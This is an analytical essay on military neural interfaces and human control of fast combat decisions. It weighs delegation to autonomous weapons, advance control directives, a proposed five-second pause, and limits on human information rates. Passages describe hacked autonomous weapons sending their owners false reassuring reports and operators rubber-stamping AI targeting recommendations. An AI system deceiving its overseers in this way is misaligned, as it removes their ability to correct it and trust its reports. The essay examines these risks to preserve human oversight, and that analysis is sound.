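British and German defence planners wrote *Human Augmentation* together, and the UK Ministry of Defence published it in May 2021 with a notice that it was not official policy. The study covers a broad range of subjects, from sleep and diet to gene editing. It treats the person as a "platform", like a ship or an aircraft, with physical, psychological and social parts. The planners built scenarios for 2050, listed the strengths, weaknesses, opportunities and threats in each, and looked for implications that recurred.

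The planners firmly state that warfare is getting faster, citing hypersonic missiles among their examples. They suggest that in the longer term, brain interfaces could connect everyone in a headquarters, give them a shared picture of the battle and speed up their decisions. Links to AI could help staff handle complexity while they contributed creativity and judgement.

The planners cite Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who in 1983 judged that a computer warning of an American missile attack was false, to show why people still matter. His example supports keeping people in authority, but it gives little support to neural interfaces. Petrov was valuable because he doubted the machine, and a faster way to send his answer would not have made him more likely to doubt it. A warning delivered straight to his brain might even have been harder to doubt.

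The study is more cautious about when brain interfaces will be ready than about what they could do. It classes them, with or without surgery, as immature technologies that raise difficult policy questions, and advises defence ministries to understand them and be ready to act. It says that better sleep, nutrition and monitoring could bring large gains much sooner. In the near term, interfaces might measure how overloaded headquarters staff are. The US Air Force is now exploring something similar with sensor-equipped headphones.

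The planners base their case for government action on rivalry between countries. They say that national interest may ultimately dictate the use of augmentation, because countries that refuse it risk "surrendering influence, prosperity and security" to countries that accept it. They give ethicists and the public a say but not the final decision. They also warn that the wait-and-see approach of liberal democracies will "cede momentum to our adversaries".

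Cyber and Specialist Operations Command's *MOD's Universal Soldier* (2021), a British military blog post about the study, compares augmentation to cyber warfare. It cites the SolarWinds hack of American government networks, which US agencies linked to Russian intelligence, and suggests that falling behind in augmentation could be even more dangerous. The comparison is imperfect because hackers can harm a country whether or not it has hackers of its own, and the usual response is better defence. The planners say that protection against augmented enemies may not require augmentation.

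### China and the fear of being left behind

The rivalry argument is strongest when an interface gives a real advantage, rivals are likely to adopt it and no agreement could stop them. A country that held back would then lack an advantage its rivals had. But the argument needs evidence about what rivals are doing, and the Western studies disagree about how much is known. The British and German planners say that potential adversaries are already developing augmentation and will not follow the same ethical and legal rules. Emanuel and colleagues found that many in their group held similar views, based on anecdotes about individual scientists. They wrote that adversaries' attitudes had "never been verified".

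Moore cited China's 2006 science and technology programme as a sign of its civilian ambitions. The State Council's 2017 AI plan listed human-in-the-loop hybrid intelligence and brain-machine collaboration as research topics, and also called for AI to support military command. In July 2025 the industry ministry and six other government bodies set targets of technical breakthroughs in neural interfaces by 2027 and two or three globally influential companies in the field by 2030. That October, the Communist Party's recommendations for the 2026–2030 five-year plan named brain-computer interfaces as a future source of economic growth. The 2025 documents concentrate on medicine, industry and consumer products.

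Chinese military writers have discussed the same problem as American ones. In *Battlefield Singularity* (2017), Elsa Kania, then at the Center for a New American Security, described an argument by Chen Hanghui of the Chinese army's command college. Chen expected combat to become too fast for the human brain to cope with, and concluded that people would have to hand much of the decision-making to machines. Other Chinese officers hoped to combine human and machine intelligence. Liu Guozhi, a general who led the military's science and technology commission, expected this hybrid to be the highest form of intelligence. Like most of the Western authors, Liu favoured the combination mainly because it would improve performance.

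There is much less evidence of military use. Binnendijk and colleagues write that devices for monitoring workers' mental states are spreading in China and that the military uses them too. Such devices might detect fatigue or anger, but commanding a weapon would require much more. The British and German planners say that the People's Liberation Army's Academy of Military Science leads China's experiments with augmentation, but give no source.

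In December 2021 the US Commerce Department restricted exports to China's Academy of Military Medical Sciences and eleven of its institutes, citing work that included "purported brain-control weaponry". The department did not describe the weapons, and the phrase could mean weapons that a brain controls or weapons that affect the brain.

In a 2024 study, Hannas, Chang and colleagues at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology examined Chinese papers on neural interfaces for healthy people. They judged that China's work on devices that need no surgery was comparable with that of other leading countries, and that its work on implants was catching up. Publications can show what scientists are studying, and sometimes that they work at military institutions, but not that an armed force has a usable device. Because such work may be secret, the absence of published evidence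 doesn't rule one out.

### The forecasts so far

By December 2026 one of the dated predictions had expired and others were approaching their deadlines.

| Forecast | Due | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Apple or Google sells a thought-controlled messaging device (business forecast that Cutter repeated) | About 2025 | Neither company sells one |
| Armed forces make practical use of brain-controlled drone swarms (laboratory's estimate that Binnendijk and colleagues repeated) | 2025–2030, counting from their report | No publicly known use |
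| Specialised operators use neural implants (Emanuel and colleagues) | 2030 | No publicly known use |
| Neural interfaces dominate military systems (Moore) | 2032 | No sign of this in public |

The consumer forecast was wrong about the product, although companies have moved in that direction. In 2025 Apple announced support for other companies' brain implants so that people with paralysis could control its devices. That same year Meta began selling a wristband that controls smart glasses, but it reads electrical signals from the muscles rather than the brain.

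Medical predictions have been more accurate. Binnendijk and colleagues quoted a Stanford researcher who expected a fully implanted, wireless interface that patients could use all day without a caregiver's help, probably in closer to five years than ten. In January 2024, as part of a trial, Neuralink put a fully implanted wireless device into a paralysed volunteer, who used it to move a cursor. This met part of the prediction, but required the kind of surgery that Cutter thought unsuitable for people.

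The Pentagon group's 2030 date now looks very ambitious. To meet it, an armed force would have about four years to choose a device, show that it is safe in healthy people, train operators and show that it works better than a screen and controls. Secret programmes might be further ahead, but that possibility does not count as a success for the forecast. The target date for general use has also moved later, from 2032 in Moore's paper to 2040 in Cutter's and 2050 in the Pentagon study, although the three did not predict exactly the same thing.

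The studies' agreement about the technology's potential is weaker evidence than it may seem. Emanuel and colleagues did not cite the two Air University papers and were not simply repeating them, but 15 of their 40 references were to work by one of their co-authors, the neuroethicist James Giordano. They cited a 2019 Neuralink paper for the claim that implants would allow rapid two-way exchange with machines. That paper reported recordings from rats. Neuralink had designed its chip to stimulate the brain as well, but the paper did not demonstrate this. The British and German planners described what appears to be the same device, with 32 electrodes on each thread. Binnendijk and colleagues quoted Neuralink's founder, Elon Musk, on the hope that a fast brain interface might solve the problem of controlling AI.

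Successive publications have also repeated the authority argument without adding new evidence. Binnendijk and colleagues drew on DARPA's descriptions of its own programmes and quoted Emondi. Patrissi's 2026 article on nuclear command then credited the argument to RAND, although RAND's game had not tested whether an interface gave anyone more control.

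## Two rival answers: delegate to machines, or set human control in advance

A force that expects to fight at machine speed has alternatives to neural interfaces. It could let machines make the fast decisions alone, or its officers could make the important decisions before the fighting starts. Where an attack can wait, lawmakers could require the machine to pause. If any of these arrangements preserves human authority as well as a neural interface would, the premise that neural interfaces are necessary is false.

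### Automatic defences already in service

Armed forces already delegate some fast decisions to the Phalanx, the Patriot and the Harpy. In an April 2026 paper, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation also lists Aegis, the system that connects radar and missiles on US Navy warships.

These weapons are a precedent for both answers, because the machine fires but an officer chose beforehand to let it. This works fairly well because such weapons look for a few distinctive things, such as a fast object in open sky or an enemy radar signal. The older systems also follow fixed rules, so engineers can work out afterwards why one fired.

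A machine-learning system learns its rules from examples and may fail without warning in surroundings the examples did not cover. Project Maven, the Pentagon's image-recognition programme, trained its early software on pictures from the American campaigns in the Middle East and Afghanistan. According to Americans for Responsible Innovation, the software was of little use for following refugees in Ukraine until the programme added satellite images from there. The Phalanx's long service is therefore weak evidence that a drone could safely choose its own targets in a town.

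### The case for delegation

Adams (2001), in *Future Warfare and the Decline of Human Decisionmaking*, predicted that people would stop making fast military decisions because coming weapons would be too fast, too small and too numerous for them to direct. The US Army War College's journal republished the article in 2011. Zweibelson (2023) thinks removing people from these decisions would break with every earlier military revolution. People still made all the decisions after the stirrup, the firearm and the atomic bomb were introduced, but advanced AI may end that role.

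John Allen, a retired Marine Corps general, and Amir Husain, a technology entrepreneur, popularised the word *hyperwar* for this kind of conflict. In a July 2017 article published by the U.S. Naval Institute, they defined it as war in which "human decision making is almost entirely absent" from Boyd's cycle. People would give broad instructions, and machines would plan, act and adapt, making thousands of smaller decisions.

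Allen and Husain illustrate the idea with two imagined attacks on an American destroyer. In the first, set in 2018, a cyber attack blinds the ship and locks its defences. A swarm of drones follows, the sailors cannot react in time, and the captain orders them to abandon ship. In the second, set in May 2027, AI defeats the cyber attack within microseconds and warns that a physical attack may be coming. The captain puts on an augmented-reality headset and, with a sweep of the hand, releases a defensive swarm that then fights by itself. The ship is damaged but survives. Afterwards the captain reflects that the crew nearly lost the ship at almost every point where a human had to act.

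Allen and Husain decided how the battle in their story would go, so it proves nothing, but their general arguments are stronger. Machines decide quickly and do not tire. A force can copy a capable program onto thousands of machines, while each new officer takes years to train. Software can also bring many weapons together at one point and disperse them before the enemy sends reinforcements, which may let a small force beat a larger one. An autonomous drone can keep working when the enemy jams its radio.

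A neural interface helps with only the first of these problems. It might give a commander a faster connection, but it does not add commanders, and orders must still reach the drone by radio. Americans for Responsible Innovation opposes full autonomy as a normal way of fighting but accepts that jamming is the strongest operational reason for it. Once the link fails, the drone must act alone or abandon its mission, even if its operator has a neural interface.

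Andrew Hill and Stephen Gerras, professors at the US Army War College, go further and argue that people make a machine-speed system worse. Their essay, *Lucy in the Chocolate Factory*, is named after an episode of the sitcom *I Love Lucy* in which two women wrap chocolates on a conveyor belt. As the belt speeds up, they hide unwrapped chocolates in their mouths and clothes. The supervisor sees that none have got through and calls for the belt to go faster.

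American officials expect people working with AI to outperform either people or AI alone. Hill and Gerras reply that even if people have abilities that machines lack, they may be unable to use them in such a system. They expect its performance to decline in three steps:

1. Sensors, autonomous weapons and networks produce a growing demand for fast, complicated decisions.
2. The people who must make those decisions fall behind, and because they cannot slow the clock, a queue forms.
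3. They clear the queue by improvising, in ways that the designers did not plan for.

An officer might approve decisions in bundles without knowing what each one contains, or accept every recommendation, an extreme form of automation bias. The officer might also change the system's settings without permission, perhaps by asking for shorter summaries or letting the software handle more cases alone. All of these clear the queue of decisions while preserving the appearance of human control. Hill and Gerras fear that small deviations could combine into a disaster because the parts of such a system depend closely on one another.

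Their main real-world example is Lavender, an AI system that Israel reportedly used to select bombing targets in Gaza. One user described spending 20 seconds on each target and having "zero added value as a human, apart from being a stamp of approval". This is good evidence of what people may do when the queue is too long, but weaker evidence that war makes such queues unavoidable, because the pressure to approve targets quickly came largely from the users' own side.

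Hill and Gerras add that an AI designed to be sensitive to human risk might make more compassionate choices than a person with an AI adviser. They cite an experiment in which people judged job applicants as less human after learning that an algorithm had selected them. The finding is worrying, but it concerns hiring and may not apply to decisions about whom to bomb.

The essay does not discuss neural interfaces, but its argument counts against them. The officers fall behind because they cannot think through so many cases, so an interface that only sped up approval would let them approve more cases without thinking. One that improved their understanding would be more useful, at least until the number of cases grew again.

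Some researchers at DARPA, which promoted N3 as a way to keep commanders involved, also appear to be exploring delegation. In *Decentralized Artificial Intelligence through Controlled Emergence (DICE)*, presented at a software conference in May 2026, Jha (2026) said that conflicts at machine speed "will need autonomous AI collectives". The title slide gives Jha's affiliation as "I2O", the abbreviation for DARPA's Information Innovation Office, but the slides do not name DARPA. They describe a line of research and are not evidence of a DARPA or Pentagon policy on who may authorise force.

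In Jha's plan, AI agents would divide a mission among themselves without a central controller, and would carry on if some failed or fell under enemy control. Software attached to each agent would keep it to its role. Jha wants the collective to work alone for long periods "while remaining under our control", but that control consists of these constraints. The slides include neither a neural interface nor a step at which a commander approves an attack. Jha reports that experiments with this kind of coordination have so far involved fewer than 50 agents and simple tasks such as gathering resources.

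### The case for deciding earlier

Elise Annett and James Giordano, of the US National Defense University, want to move human decisions earlier instead of removing them. By the time someone has to approve a strike, software has already positioned forces and ranked targets, so few options remain. Requiring approval at every step would allow more choice but lose the machine's speed. In Breaking Defense's *Synthesized Command & Control*, they propose building the commander's intentions into the software beforehand. Giordano co-wrote *Cyborg Soldier 2050*, which forecast brain implants, but this proposal does not involve a neural interface.

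Annett and Giordano describe their model with the mathematics of filters. A(ƒ) represents the machine's activity at each frequency ƒ. Low frequencies stand for things that change slowly, such as the mission's purpose and the rules of engagement, and high frequencies stand for quick reactions to local events. A weighting function, W(ƒ), strengthens or weakens the activity at each frequency to give the system's actual behaviour, S(ƒ). Under such a filter, a group of drones might be free to dodge and change route but unable to cross the river at the edge of its area.

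At present, Annett and Giordano's mathematics is more an analogy than an engineering method. They do not explain how to find the frequency of an order such as "spare the bridge", and they report no trial. They also use S(ƒ) for the system's behaviour in the text but for the supervisor's constraints in a diagram. Their basic point does not need the mathematics, though, because a person who decides what a machine may do has more influence than one who approves its last step.

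*Losing the Loop* (Annett and Giordano, 2026), an essay published a month earlier, describes five levels of autonomy. At the lowest level, software gathers data and a person makes the decision. At the third, the software carries out limited tasks while someone supervises. At the fourth, it chooses and acts within an approved mission, so people exercise authority by designing and authorising the system. At the fifth, no one is involved when the system acts, and control depends on earlier testing and on limits in military doctrine.

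Annett and Giordano admit that moving control earlier reduces human influence "at the moment it matters most", so their April essay still requires human checkpoints when an operation reaches certain levels of escalation. This seems to conflict with their complaint in May that approval comes too late, but the two positions are compatible if the checkpoints come before each new phase of an operation rather than before each strike.

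Devitt (2023), in *Meaningful Human Command*, explains how officers might decide in advance. Training can speed up intuitive responses to some extent, but Devitt argues that it cannot speed up careful deliberation, so officers have to deliberate when there is time. Devitt's model is the advance care directive, in which patients record the treatment they would want if they became unable to decide. An "advance control directive" would similarly record officers' decisions for a machine that will act too fast, or too far out of contact, for anyone to intervene.

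A commander would prepare the directive with lawyers, engineers and experts in simulation. They would run the machine through imagined engagements, slowing down a cyber defence, for instance, until people could follow each decision and judge whether it was right. The directive would then specify:

- the missions the machine may carry out
- the terrain and weather in which it may operate
- the commander's aims and the risks the commander accepts
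- who is responsible for each function
- the records the machine must keep for later review

The commander who signed it would be responsible for what the machine did, provided they were well informed, competent and free to refuse.

Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026), in *Meaningful Human Command*, use the same phrase for a looser arrangement based on mission command, in which commanders set an operation's purpose and acceptable risk and let subordinates choose the method. They find meaningful human control too restrictive because it assumes that machines have little autonomy and that people will micromanage them. But mission command depends on trust and shared understanding between people, and the paper answers "yes and no" for several mission command principles when it considers whether machines can satisfy them.

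The simplest instructions are limits on area, time and type of target. The Pentagon's directive already requires limits on time and area. Suppose that each hour, in each square kilometre, there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that the software mistakes a harmless vehicle for a target. A drone that covers 100 square kilometres for six hours would make 0.6 such mistakes on average. If an officer reduces the area to 25 square kilometres and the time to two hours, the average falls to 0.05, a twelfth as many. The officer sets these limits in advance, so does not need fast reactions.

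### A minimum of five seconds

Americans for Responsible Innovation wants Congress to pass a law requiring that people have at least five seconds to decide before an autonomous weapon makes a lethal attack. Commanders could waive the delay if a mission required it, but would have to notify Congress. The law would exempt defensive systems that must respond immediately, presumably including the Phalanx.

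The group bases the five-second figure on research into how quickly people grasp a situation, including a laboratory study of drivers in automated cars. It concludes that people understand too little in under about three seconds and that their understanding keeps improving until about seven. It accepts that five seconds makes judgement possible but does not guarantee it, and that operators also need training and clear displays.

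Guaranteeing soldiers five seconds may not be enough, judging by the group's own example. The group says the Patriot crews that shot down friendly aircraft in 2003 had ten seconds or less, and argues that in so short a time there was no meaningful difference between automatic and manual operation. Other accounts, however, give the crew that hit the British Tornado about a minute.

Large numbers of targets cause another problem. A person who spent five seconds on each of 500 targets would need almost 42 minutes. A single five-second countdown for all 500 would be quicker, but nobody could examine them all in that time. The law would have to specify how many decisions each person could handle.

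The proposal's greatest benefit may be that it makes human approval the default, so anyone who wants to remove it must justify the change. For many attacks, the delay would matter little. The group quotes Paul Scharre, an expert on autonomous weapons, who points out that people need only authorise the targets and can leave the steering to the weapon.

A compulsory wait would also make a neural interface of little use in these attacks. If the weapon cannot fire for five seconds, an interface that delivers the order three-tenths of a second sooner does not make the weapon fire earlier, and at most gives the operator that much longer to think.

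### What happens when something unexpected occurs

Experts have underestimated the importance of human skill before. Herr (2015), in *Will Humans Matter in the Wars of 2030?*, recalls that American planners in the 1960s expected missiles to make dogfighting obsolete. They largely stopped teaching it and bought a fighter without a built-in gun. The Navy and the Air Force then each lost one aircraft over Vietnam for every two they destroyed. The Air Force tried to improve its technology and saw no gain. The Navy improved its pilots' training, and from 1970 to 1973 it destroyed more than twelve aircraft for each one it lost.

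This is a useful warning about untested technology, but the missiles of the 1960s did not make tactical decisions. In 2020 an AI program beat an experienced F-16 pilot in all five of their simulated dogfights. Some of Herr's other examples are also out of date, such as the claim that image-recognition systems could not reliably find a traffic light from a moving car.

Herr's stronger argument is that an attacker who hacks autonomous weapons can turn them into a liability, and the weapons may go on sending their owner reassuring reports. Herr calls this the "cyber-autonomy paradox" and recommends keeping people near the front, where they may notice that a reported position is wrong. A neural interface would not necessarily help a commander spot the false reports, because they would arrive through the interface.

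Johnson (2022) objects to delegation more broadly, arguing that AI cannot reliably or safely replace people in understanding the strategic environment. AI has improved so much since 2022 that its limits at that time are no longer a sufficient reason to reject delegation. Johnson also emphasises that war is novel and uncertain, which is still a problem for any system that learns from past examples. But it is a problem for people too, and it affects orders written in advance at least as much as it affects delegation.

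Devitt acknowledges that planning in advance can fail. Research has often found that medical directives do not improve the outcomes that matter, because a patient's condition changes quickly and earlier conversations rarely covered what happened. Devitt also cites the battle of Goose Green in the Falklands War, where a detailed plan nearly led British forces to disaster. Devitt replies that officers can restrict machines to functions for which planning works, and that a machine will keep to the instructions set in advance. In war that reliability can also be a fault, since the machine may carry out an order after the reason for it has disappeared.

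Advance controls can fail even in foreseeable situations if people misunderstand them. After a Patriot battery shot down the Tornado, the US Army kept launchers on standby so that firing would require a deliberate human step. Less than two weeks later, an officer ordered launchers made ready, intending only to prepare them. The change of status caused the system to fire automatically, shooting down a US Navy fighter and killing the pilot. According to Americans for Responsible Innovation, the officer either did not know this would happen or forgot under pressure.

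The danger also depends on what a machine does when events fall outside its instructions. An attacking drone can usually break off and lose only an opportunity, but a ship's gun cannot safely stop firing while a missile is approaching. Limits set in advance are therefore more useful for attacks than for last-second defence. However, last-second defence mostly targets missiles and drones, and many governments already accept automatic fire against them.

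### Whether the slower side loses

An opinion writer for The Cipher Brief, an American national security site, argues that human review is a structural disadvantage against an enemy that does without it. The writer's best evidence comes from cybersecurity. An industry tracker called the Zero Day Clock measures the average time between the disclosure of a software flaw and the first known attack that uses it. The average fell to a year in about 2021, a month in 2025 and a day in 2026. The tracker projected that it would fall to an hour before the end of 2026 and to a minute by 2028.

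A person can approve a repair within a day, and probably within an hour. A minute is too short for a proper review, so if repairs had to happen that quickly, defenders would need to authorise some in advance. They can usually undo a bad repair, unlike a lethal strike. The Cipher Brief's writer makes a similar distinction and does not recommend rushing into fully autonomous killing. The writer mainly objects to reviewers who cannot check the machine's work, because they slow it down without making it safer.

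Delay loses a battle only if the enemy can take advantage of it. Five seconds could be fatal to a ship under missile attack but would rarely matter in a strike on a warehouse. A force could therefore let its defences fire automatically and still take time to review its attacks.

The "flash crash" of May 2010 is an encouraging example of a pause in financial markets. An exchange's software stopped trading in an important futures contract for five seconds, and prices began to recover soon afterwards. But the exchange could stop every trader in that contract at once, while a law passed by Congress would slow only American weapons. Where speed decides the outcome, a pause would therefore work better as part of an agreement with rivals.

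### What is left for a neural interface

Supporters of delegation give up much of the authority premise without refuting the necessity premise. Without the authority premise, there is little reason to connect a commander to the weapon. Allen and Husain let commanders keep some authority by giving broad instructions, while Hill and Gerras suspect that authority over each decision would be an illusion in fast, intense fighting. Someone who believes that people must decide when to kill can reject both views, but still has to show that an interface would give commanders real control.

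Limits set in advance directly challenge the premise that human control requires neural interfaces. If officers can confine a weapon to a small area, a short period and an easily recognised type of target, they have substantial authority over it without such an interface. The five-second rule challenges the premise only for attacks that can wait, and it exempts many of the fast engagements for which people propose neural interfaces.

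An interface could still help when something unforeseen happens in the last moments of an attack. Suppose a drone is two seconds from hitting a permitted target when a school bus turns into the road. An operator watching the video might stop the drone a few tenths of a second sooner through an interface than by pressing a switch, which could save the people on the bus. Delegation would protect them only if the software recognised the bus, and advance orders would protect them only if they covered such a case. The interface would help only if the radio link was working, the operator had already noticed the bus and understood the danger, and too little time was left to press a switch.

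## How fast combat decisions are and where human time goes

Saving a few tenths of a second matters most to someone who has only a second or so to act. The time available for military tasks ranges from under a millisecond to several months. The premise that some combat will run faster than unaided people can manage is true of the fastest tasks, but that does not mean a neural interface would let people keep up with them.

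### How much time different tasks allow

| Task | Rough time available | When a person can usefully decide |
|---|---|---|
| One exchange between attacking and defending software | A millisecond or less | Beforehand |
| Stopping a rocket-propelled grenade | Less than half a second | Beforehand |
| Last-ditch missile defence of a ship | 1 to 5 seconds | Mostly beforehand, with a slim chance to intervene |
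| Air combat | A fraction of a second to a minute | Before and during the fight |
| Striking a target found through intelligence | Minutes to days | At the time |
| Planning a campaign | Days to months | At the time |

In the fastest defensive tasks, the time to respond depends on how soon the incoming weapon will hit. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Minutes to Seconds to Machines Running the Whole Show* gives the example of Trophy, which protects armoured vehicles by destroying grenades and missiles within milliseconds. Guns that shoot down rockets and mortar shells have a few seconds to respond after radar detects a target. The Aegis and Patriot systems also work in seconds, so their supervisors have only a short time to step in.

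Decision times vary more in air combat. A pilot in a turning fight may have a fraction of a second in which a burst of gunfire would hit. But a missile that averages a kilometre a second takes 40 seconds to reach an aircraft 40 kilometres away, and the pilot can think before launching it.

Cyber operations vary even more in speed. Software can block a connection in about a millisecond, yet intruders often spend days or weeks inside a network before they do any damage. People may therefore be too slow for the individual exchanges but still have time to make decisions about the operation as a whole.

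### The stages of a reaction

Suppose that a symbol on a screen changes colour and an operator, with a finger already on the button, must choose whether to press it. A person who knows exactly what to do can respond to a light in about a quarter of a second. A simple choice takes longer, and half a second is a reasonable figure. That time divides up roughly as follows:

| Stage | Time (milliseconds) | What an interface might save |
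|---|---|---|
| Seeing: the signal travels from the eye to the visual part of the brain | 60 | Most of it, if the device could write a clear alert into the brain |
| Recognising the symbol | 90 | Little |
| Deciding what to do | 230 | Nothing directly |
| Sending the command to the hand muscles | 20 | All of it |
| Moving the finger | 100 | All of it |

The first two figures fit a 1996 experiment by Simon Thorpe and colleagues. They showed people photographs for 20 milliseconds each, and the EEG responses to pictures with and without an animal began to differ after about 150 milliseconds. *Artificial Stupidity* allows up to 100 milliseconds for the brain to process a complex image. Researchers can time the command to the muscles by applying a magnetic pulse to the part of the brain that controls the hand. The hand twitches about 20 milliseconds later.

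Deciding is the most variable stage. In 1952 the psychologist William Hick changed the number of options in a simple choice task and found that reaction time rose with the logarithm of that number, as *Information Rate in Humans during Visuomotor Tracking* recounts. Hick's law can take the form

T = a + b log₂N

where T is the reaction time, N is the number of equally likely options, b is the time for each bit of choice and a covers everything else. Zheng and Meister (2024), in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, put performance in such experiments at about 5 bits per second, which makes b about 200 milliseconds. Going from two options to eight adds two bits, and therefore about 400 milliseconds. That is more than three times as long as the last two stages in the table put together.

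People can respond much faster when they know what to expect. *Human information processing in complex networks* (2019) reports experiments in which participants responded to sequences where some stimuli were more likely than others to come next. Each extra bit of surprise added only 32 milliseconds to their reaction time. Training can therefore shorten the deciding stage, although an enemy has good reason to do something the operator has not practised for.

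Pressing a switch takes longer if the hand has to travel to it. Paul Fitts, another psychologist of the 1950s, measured the difficulty of reaching a target as log₂(2D/W), where D is its distance and W its width. A switch 2 centimetres wide and 32 centimetres away has a difficulty of 5 bits. At the 10 bits per second that people manage in such tasks, reaching it takes half a second. A neural interface could save all of that time, but so could a switch under the operator's thumb, which is why fighter aircraft have had their most urgent controls on the stick and throttle for decades.

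### What a faster command is worth

For the operator whose finger is on the button, bypassing the last two stages would save about 120 milliseconds, minus the time the interface needs to read the brain. A device that detected the preparation for a movement might save somewhat more. If the net saving is 150 to 200 milliseconds, it amounts to:

- 30 to 40 per cent of a half-second reaction
- 1.5 to 2 per cent of a ten-second engagement
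- less than 0.2 per cent of a two-minute targeting decision

The first of these is a large gain. A grenade flying at 250 metres a second covers 100 metres in 0.4 seconds, so an operator who takes half a second responds too late. With the interface, the operator would respond after 0.3 to 0.35 seconds, leaving the countermeasure only 0.05 to 0.1 seconds to work. The operator would also have to be looking in the right direction when the enemy fired, and would have little to judge, since a grenade is clearly a legitimate target.

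Percentages can understate the value of a small time saving when an order arrives close to the deadline, as in the case of the drone and the school bus. A drone flying at 50 metres a second travels 10 metres, about the length of the bus, in a fifth of a second. How often such a saving prevents a disaster depends on how often people understand the danger with less than a fifth of a second to spare.

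A neural interface helps least in cyber exchanges that take a millisecond each, where the speed premise is most clearly true. An operator who saves 200 milliseconds of a half-second reaction still needs 300 milliseconds, during which the programs complete 300 exchanges. Removing the hand movement does not solve this, because 60 exchanges pass before the signal from the eye reaches the visual part of the brain, and another 50 would pass in the 50 milliseconds that DARPA allowed N3 equipment for reading and writing. A commander can decide beforehand what the software may do, or halt it after a few hundred exchanges, but cannot approve each one.

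### Ten bits per second

An interface might also help commanders by carrying more information, even if it did not deliver each order much sooner. Elon Musk has said that people have a "bandwidth problem" because fingers are too slow for communicating with computers. Zheng and Meister, neuroscientists at the California Institute of Technology, disagree because they estimate that human behaviour conveys only about 10 bits per second, whether or not it involves the fingers.

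They begin with a fast typist, who copies 120 words a minute, or two words a second. At five characters a word, that is ten keystrokes a second. English is so predictable that each character carries only about one bit of information, so the typist's rate is

2 words/s × 5 characters/word × 1 bit/character = 10 bits/s.

Meister told The Transmitter that a typist could produce any of about 1,000 strings of letters in the next second, and that choosing among 1,000 possibilities takes about 10 bits. Small differences in how hard the typist hits the keys do not count because they do not change the text.

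To find out whether the fingers cause the limit, Zheng and Meister looked for tasks that separate taking in information from acting on it. In blindfolded speedcubing, competitors study a scrambled Rubik's cube, put on a blindfold and solve it from memory. The cube has about 2⁶⁵ possible arrangements, so identifying one requires 65 bits. A record holder studied the cube for about 5.5 seconds, taking in 11.8 bits per second. Competitors also tend to spend about as long studying the cube as turning it. If the hands were the main obstacle, the turning should take much longer.

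Memory contests give similar results. One champion memorised the order of a shuffled pack of cards in 12.74 seconds, or about 18 bits per second. Another memorised 1,467 binary digits in five minutes, or about 5 bits per second. In *The Capacity of Cognitive Control Estimated from a Perceptual Decision Making Task*, Wu, Dufford and colleagues (2016) found a lower limit of 3 to 4 bits per second for the mental processes that select and prioritise information. They measured how accuracy changed as they varied how uncertain the stimuli were and how long people saw them.

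Ten bits per second is a round number for a fairly wide range. Zheng and Meister's table includes 39 bits per second for speech, 28 to 45 for reading and 30 to 50 for recognising objects. But even 50 bits per second is far less than the senses transmit. They estimate that the light-sensitive cells for colour vision in one eye can transmit about 1.6 billion bits per second, and that the optic nerve carries up to 100 million.

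*Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) describes a more serious objection from the neuroscientists Sauerbrei and Pruszynski, who argue that the limit applies to deliberate thought but not to the unconscious control of movement, which occupies most of the nervous system. Someone walking over rough ground continually adjusts dozens of muscles without choosing each adjustment. Sauerbrei nonetheless called the findings on conscious tasks "airtight", according to Case Western Reserve University's *Med's Britton Sauerbrei examines a new study* (2025).

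This objection helps the performance argument for neural interfaces more than the authority argument. A pilot's skilled, unconscious corrections might pass through an interface at a high rate and make an aircraft easier to fly. But deciding whether to kill someone is supposed to be deliberate, and the low estimate applies to deliberate thinking.

Delegating details to software shortens a commander's task far more than a faster channel between the commander and the machines does. Suppose a commander has to assign each of 500 drones to one of four targets. Each choice takes 2 bits, so the whole plan takes 1,000 bits, or 100 seconds at 10 bits per second. At 40 bits per second, about the rate of speech, it would still take 25 seconds. If the commander instead sends the whole swarm to one target and lets software arrange the details, the order contains only 2 bits, which ordinary speech can easily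 carry.

The amount of information in an answer is also a poor guide to how much thought it needs. The choice between "strike" and "do not strike" is one bit, but a responsible officer may need ten minutes to make it. Angle illustrates this in *The Speed of Human Thought, and Its Implications for Brain-Computer Interfaces* with Hamlet, who spent a whole soliloquy on a choice between two options.

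People already have output channels that roughly match these rates. Interfaces that don't require surgery are much slower. *Comparison of Point-and-Click Performance Between the Brainfingers BCI and the Mouse* reported about 5 to 6 bits per second for the mouse and under 0.5 for the interface. Better devices could close that gap, but Zheng and Meister predict that even Musk's brain would communicate with a computer at about 10 bits per second and that a telephone would do just as well. Anthony Zador, a neuroscientist not involved in their study, told Scientific American that "no amount of neural engineering may be able to bypass" the limit on conscious thought.

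### Could an interface speed up thinking itself?

Advocates can reply that these measurements describe people using ordinary eyes, hands and voices. The brain may form plans faster than the body can express them, and a direct link might reveal faster thought that typing tests cannot detect. Jiang (2026), in *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?*, accepts that this is an open empirical question. The speedcubing result counts against the idea, though, because the time spent studying the cube involves little movement.

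An interface could also start work before the person has finished acting. Jiang notes that brain signals can let a system predict that someone is about to reach, speak or select a target. A drone could then turn towards the likely target while its operator was still deciding, which would save time without committing anyone to an attack.

A weapon that fired on such a signal could go off when the person had decided against it, because people prepare some actions and then cancel them, and they think of words that they choose not to say. Jiang therefore distinguishes a brain state that a computer can decode from a message that the person has selected and confirmed. If confirming the order takes a quarter of a second, that is longer than the 200 milliseconds saved by detecting the intention early.

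Writing to the brain might help with the earlier stages. An alert sent directly to the visual part of the brain could save most of the 60 milliseconds a signal takes to get there from the eye. A more ambitious device would deliver the meaning of a scene, so that a commander simply knew the approaching aircraft was an airliner. Angle, whose company Paradromics makes brain implants, suggests that some brain areas may hold compact, high-level representations that an interface could use to create rich experiences with relatively little data.

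If such a device worked, it would speed up recognition as well as seeing, which would answer the bottleneck objection. But sending more data would not by itself speed up recognition. Angle, who sells high-capacity interfaces, concedes that human behaviour runs at roughly 10 to 50 bits per second and that extra sensory input is unlikely to increase that rate, because the eyes and ears already supply far more than people can use. Angle argues for these interfaces mainly as a way to restore movement, sensation and a feeling of control to disabled people.

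The brain's tendency to do one thing at a time would remain an obstacle. When two tasks compete, people delay the second until they have dealt with the first, and even chess grandmasters consider moves one after another. An officer who received two warnings directly in the brain would still have to think about them one at a time.

Brain stimulation might instead help people learn faster. Jiang thinks it could guide changes in the brain during training, although stimulation alone could not supply a physical skill, which also depends on the learner's muscles, senses and practice. An operator who had learned to recognise more situations would decide sooner, as practised people do in reaction tests. In that case, however, the stimulation would be used during training, and the operator could fight with an ordinary screen and button.

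### A target every 86 seconds

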